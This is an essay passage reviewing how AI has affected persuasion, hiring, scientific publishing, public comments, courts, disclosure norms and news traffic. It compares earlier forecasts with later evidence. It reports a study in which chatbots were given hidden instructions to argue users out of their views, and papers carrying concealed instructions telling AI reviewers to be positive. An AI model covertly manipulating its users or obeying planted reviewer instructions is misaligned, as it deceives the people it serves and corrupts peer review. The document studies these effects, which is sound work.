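All these people had agreed to sit through a political argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbots had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others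 used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The one-point change could be chance, though there was a small effect on a finer measure.

The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few chances to persuade. The researchers had chosen basic income because it fits conversations about work and money, yet after five weeks only a third of the people in the hidden group had heard anything about it. They then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page, but by the end 40 percent of the hidden group had still heard nothing. The hidden remarks were also weak. They ran to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group,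 and people who received more of them were no more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it to a friend.

This helps explain why the frightening results and the quiet elections can both be real. A chatbot changes a vote only if the voter discusses politics with it, accepts its argument and still believes it on election day. Forecasters thought hard about whether voters would accept the argument and neglected the other two steps. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, just before the American midterm elections. About one in 200 American conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, concerned elections or voting, and in one in 10,000 the user asked whom to vote for.

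A small effect could still matter in a very close race. If a company's chatbot reached a fifth of a state's voters and secretly switched 1% of their votes from one candidate to the other, the margin would shift by 0.4 points. In 2020 Biden won Georgia by 0.24 points and Arizona by 0.31. The assumed effect may be too large, because Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm views and paid people to talk to the chatbot at least ten times a week. It may also be too small, because a company could train a model to persuade, while the researchers only gave it an instruction. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, and users noticed at once. A subtler attempt would be harder to spot, but the experiment suggests that it would also have less effect.

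### When good writing becomes cheap

Many institutions rely on evidence that people trust because it takes effort or ability to produce. A good cover letter shows that the applicant read the advertisement and can write, but it shows neither if a machine can write such a letter in seconds.

On Freelancer.com, where people bid for short pieces of work, a client may receive about 60 applications within a few minutes (Tuck School of Business, *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*). Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that clients on the site were willing to pay noticeably more for a worker whose application addressed their particular job before language models arrived, but not afterwards.

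Galdin and Silbert then built a mathematical model of the market and removed the information in the letters. In the simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often than before and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including what clients do when letters stop helping, though people often quote them as observed results. The model leaves out, for example, the possibility that a client might ask for a trial task.

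In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) examined more than two million preprints, papers that scientists post before peer review. Scientists who began using language models then posted 24 to 89 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. Papers with more elaborate writing had previously been more likely to be accepted by a journal. Among papers written with AI help, they were less likely to be accepted, so an editor who relied on good prose to sort submissions would now do worse than one who ignored it.

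Peer reviewers also use language models. Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that these models had substantially modified between 7 and 17 percent of the text in reviews for several AI conferences, with a higher share in reviews submitted close to the deadline. They found no similar rise in reviews for the Nature group of journals. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive. This tactic makes sense only if authors expect reviewers to break rules against using AI, and predictions of it from before 2022 are hard to find.

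Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, predicted the trouble with public comments and demonstrated it in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. American agencies must invite the public to comment on many of their proposals. Weiss used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a plan to change Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for poorer people's health care, and submitted them to the government's website. They made up more than half of all the comments received. People he asked to tell his comments from real ones did no better than chance. He then told the agency and withdrew them. This was a forecast in the form of a small trial, like Kiesler's experiments with managers.

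People could submit millions of fake public comments to a government agency without language models. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 about rules for internet providers were fake. It is unknown how many comments AI writes now, or whether any agency has changed a rule because of them.

The use of AI in complaints is better documented. Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024 about 18 percent of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator had been written with AI help. Other researchers found that complainants who had such help were more likely to get relief from the company. This is an improvement if it only means that people who write badly now get a fair hearing. But companies may have been using well-written letters to guess who would persist, and if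 so, they will soon need another method.

Brundage and colleagues predicted that enemies would deliberately use machines to swamp channels of information. Applicants, scientists and dissatisfied customers have done much of the swamping instead, for ordinary reasons. The forecast was likely to miss them because it covered only people trying to do harm.

### Invented cases in court

When lawyers cite earlier rulings, judges have usually been able to assume that the rulings exist. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and a judge fined them $5,000. The programmer Simon Willison guessed at the time that the story would spread widely and deter other lawyers from doing the same, but in May 2025 he called that guess naive (Willison 2025).

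By then Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had begun to list court decisions around the world involving material invented by AI. MPR News (2025) reported 206 cases in July 2025, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported 2,334 in November 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries involving a lawyer and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. Some of the rise must come from Charlotin starting to look for such cases and judges learning to check for invented material.

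The list counts decisions in which a court discussed invented material, and Charlotin notes that it leaves out the larger number of fake citations that no court mentioned. It also gives no total for comparison. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, so the 587 American entries involving a lawyer would amount to about one lawyer in 2,200, even if each entry concerned a different lawyer. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

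The number has also begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, though the latest figures may rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He credits better AI models, and newer models do invent fewer cases. Willison was wrong about the direction for at least two years, and if the number keeps falling, it will be mostly for a reason he did not give. Any list will miss most arguments that cite real cases but harm the client, a less obvious kind of mistake that *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) warns about.

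Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, gave an earlier warning. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT was released, he used it to write most of a paper on what it meant for legal services. His abstract describes its answers as "imperfect and at times problematic", which is broad enough to include invented cases but doesn't mention them.

British courts have had the same trouble on a smaller scale. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's list of suspected and confirmed cases, reached 100 in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that found at least 25 cases that year with undisclosed AI use or other problems. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother in an assault case and asked for the most "tear-jerking"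 victim statement it could write. Such a statement matters to a judge because the words come from the person who suffered. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

### Saying that AI helped

Before most people had used AI, they disagreed about whether it should identify itself. In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that called a hair salon and booked an appointment in a voice with convincing "ums". Many people objected that the woman at the salon didn't know she was talking to a machine, and Google promised that Duplex would identify itself. That September California made it illegal to use an undisclosed bot to deceive someone into buying something or voting a certain way.

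These early arguments were about machines that pass for people, and left open what people should disclose about their own use of machines. After ChatGPT's release, the journal *Science* banned AI-written text in January 2023, then allowed it that November if authors disclosed it. In May 2023, a Texas judge began requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked anything AI wrote. The federal appeals court that covers Texas considered a similar rule but declined to adopt it.

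Many scientific journals now require authors to disclose their use of AI, but few authors do. He and Bu (2025) found that about 70 percent of 5,114 journals had adopted a policy on AI, usually one that requires disclosure. Of some 75,000 papers published since 2023 whose full text they searched, 76 disclosed AI use. Kobak and colleagues separately estimated that at least 13 percent of biomedical abstracts in 2024 showed signs of AI help, so most authors who used it must not have disclosed it.

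People who hid their use of AI may have had good reason. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments in which people judged students, managers, job applicants and others who did or did not admit to using AI. Those who admitted it were trusted less, but those exposed by someone else were trusted even less. A disclosure rule will be hard to turn into a habit if people lose trust by following it. Telephone companies had similar trouble when they tried to stop people from making social calls.

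Expectations about using AI also differ between schools and workplaces. Using it is increasingly normal in legal work, Hicks reports, and in one survey of students who worked at law firms in the summer of 2026, 96 percent of respondents said they had used it there. But some law schools, including Berkeley's, bar it for most coursework, so a student can be forbidden to do in class what her employer expects of her. An observer in 2018 who expected a norm of disclosure would have predicted the rules correctly but not how people behave, and nobody seems to have predicted that the same person would face opposite expectations at school and at work.

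### Answers instead of visits

News organisations earn money from visits to their sites, and many visitors used to come from search engines. In March 2022 Chirag Shah and Emily Bender warned in *Situating Search* that a system which answers questions directly would deprive people of the chance to compare and judge sources. In February 2024 the consultancy Gartner predicted that the volume of searches on traditional engines would drop by 25 percent by 2026 as people turned to chatbots.

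Google kept reporting growth in searches through 2025, but it had begun to put an AI summary above the results, and people who saw one had less need to visit other sites. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to results pages with a summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits to pages that had one.

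The comparison exaggerates the effect of summaries if Google tends to show them for simple questions, which people would have left without clicking anyway. Still, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, using data from more than 2,500 news sites, reported that visits from Google search fell by about a third in the year to November 2025. Some of that drop may reflect other changes Google made, or a quieter year after an American presidential election. Gartner was roughly right that publishers would lose visitors but wrong about how, because the search engine itself began answering questions as a chatbot does.

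In 1982, Tydeman and colleagues expected each household to get its own news. Nobody has yet measured whether residents know less about their town council when the local paper loses a third of the readers it gets from search and everyone gets a good summary of whatever it still reports.

### Measured, inferred or feared

The table sorts these effects by the evidence for them in late 2026. Measured effects have been counted or produced in an experiment. Inferred effects rest on a model or on a comparison that doesn't rule out other causes. Feared effects are supported by an argument but not by data on the effects themselves.

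| Effect | Early forecast | What the forecast got wrong | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI fakes decide a national election | 2018 | Size | Feared; researchers have counted the fakes but can't trace the votes |
| Politicians gain by calling true reports fake | 2018 | Medium | Measured in experiments |
| AI argues better than skilled people | 2023 | Nothing so far | Measured, in text |
| A chatbot quietly changes its users' politics | 2018, of media platforms | Size | Measured as very small, on one issue |
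| Cover letters say less about the applicant | 2018, as a flood of noise | Cause | Measured on one website |
| Employers hire worse workers | None found before ChatGPT | Omission | Inferred from a model |
| Polished manuscripts stop indicating good ones | 2018, as a flood of noise | Cause | Measured |
| AI comments sway government agencies | 2019 | Too early to grade | Feared; one trial showed it was possible |
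| Lawyers cite invented cases | 2022, in general terms | Too vague to grade | Measured, without a denominator |
| Invented cases lower trust in courts | None found before 2023 | Omission | Feared |
| People must disclose AI help | 2018, for bots only | Who must disclose | Rules and compliance measured |
| News sites lose visitors | 2024 | Cause | Fall measured; AI's share inferred |

"None found" is weak evidence that no forecast was made. Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling implies that a signal loses its value when anybody can produce it easily. An economist who knew about GPT-2 could quickly have used that theory to write the forecast about hiring, and somebody may have done so.

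### Whether AI destroys institutions

The table omits the most sweeping fear about institutions because it came later. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025), law professors at Boston University, argue that current AI systems are a "death sentence" for the rule of law, universities, the press and democracy. They define an institution as the norms and values that people share in a field such as medicine, as distinct from organisations such as hospitals. People accept a court's decision partly because they accept the roles and rules by which it decides.

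On their account, AI damages institutions in three ways. People who hand skilled work to machines lose the skill and fail to pass it on. Managers automate decisions, which removes the moments when someone would have objected. People who deal with machines all day deal less with each other and lose the habits of cooperation that institutions need. Hendrix (2026), who interviewed the two in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, notes that in their view the damage doesn't depend on anyone misusing AI. Brundage and colleagues had excluded this kind of effect.

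Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, lavishly praised Hartzog and Silbey's paper. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he asked only that the title say "generative AI", because the argument concerns present systems and not every possible one. But Hartzog and Silbey also use "AI" to mean facial recognition and software that removes social media posts.

Perlman's reply questions the comparison behind the claim that AI destroys institutions. According to his abstract, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Hartzog and Silbey compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to be, not with universities and courts as they work now. The choice of comparison matters for the invented citations. In Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 American entries, or 59 percent, involve people representing themselves, often because they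 can't get a lawyer. For them, the alternative to a chatbot that sometimes invents cases may be no help at all. Perlman's objection applies less well to the 587 entries involving lawyers, whose clients were paying for someone to check.

Paul Horwitz, reviewing both papers for the legal journal Jotwell, accepts Perlman's argument but thinks it somewhat beside the point. He doubts that AI started the trouble and thinks it is making existing trouble worse. Reporters at *The New York Times* were already ignoring the division between news and opinion in 2020, when they protested against an opinion editor and their publisher gave way. Polls support Horwitz's view, since Americans' trust in their courts began to fall too early for AI to be a likely cause.

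Nobody can grade Hartzog and Silbey's forecast, because it has no date and no measure. They write that using AI inside an institution gives the institution a "half-life", but they don't say how long it is. Their claim is best tested one step at a time. For example, if institutions can no longer adapt, they should fail to respond when AI disrupts them, but several have responded quickly.

Within three weeks of the fake Biden calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law already banned cloned voices in automated calls. Courts have used existing rules to fine lawyers for citing invented cases. In Vaquill's count, the median payment is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000. Several judges have written that they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had owned up. At least one American state now requires verification in court filings that the cited authorities exist,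 according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research, limited each scientist to six applications a year after one submitted more than 40 in a single round. The main preprint server for computer science stopped accepting review articles that had not passed peer review. Munger, in *Saving Academics from Themselves*, expects the university to survive, though he doubts that academics will like what it becomes.

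These responses can also hurt honest applicants. The limit of six applications applies even to a scientist with more than six good ideas. If clients on a freelancing website stop reading letters, they will probably rely more on reviews from past customers, which newcomers don't have. Employers who can't trust applications may go back to hiring people they know. Nobody has measured how far these changes have gone, but they would be second-level effects of the kind Sproull and Kiesler described, since they change who gets heard.

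The best evidence for Hartzog and Silbey's argument comes from judges. In 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations and other errors, and later explained that staff members had used AI to draft them. Lawyers in the two cases had noticed the errors by reading the rulings closely and comparing them with the sources. Both courts have since tightened their checks, which looks like adaptation, but courts will keep catching such mistakes only as long as someone on one side of the case or the other still does that work.
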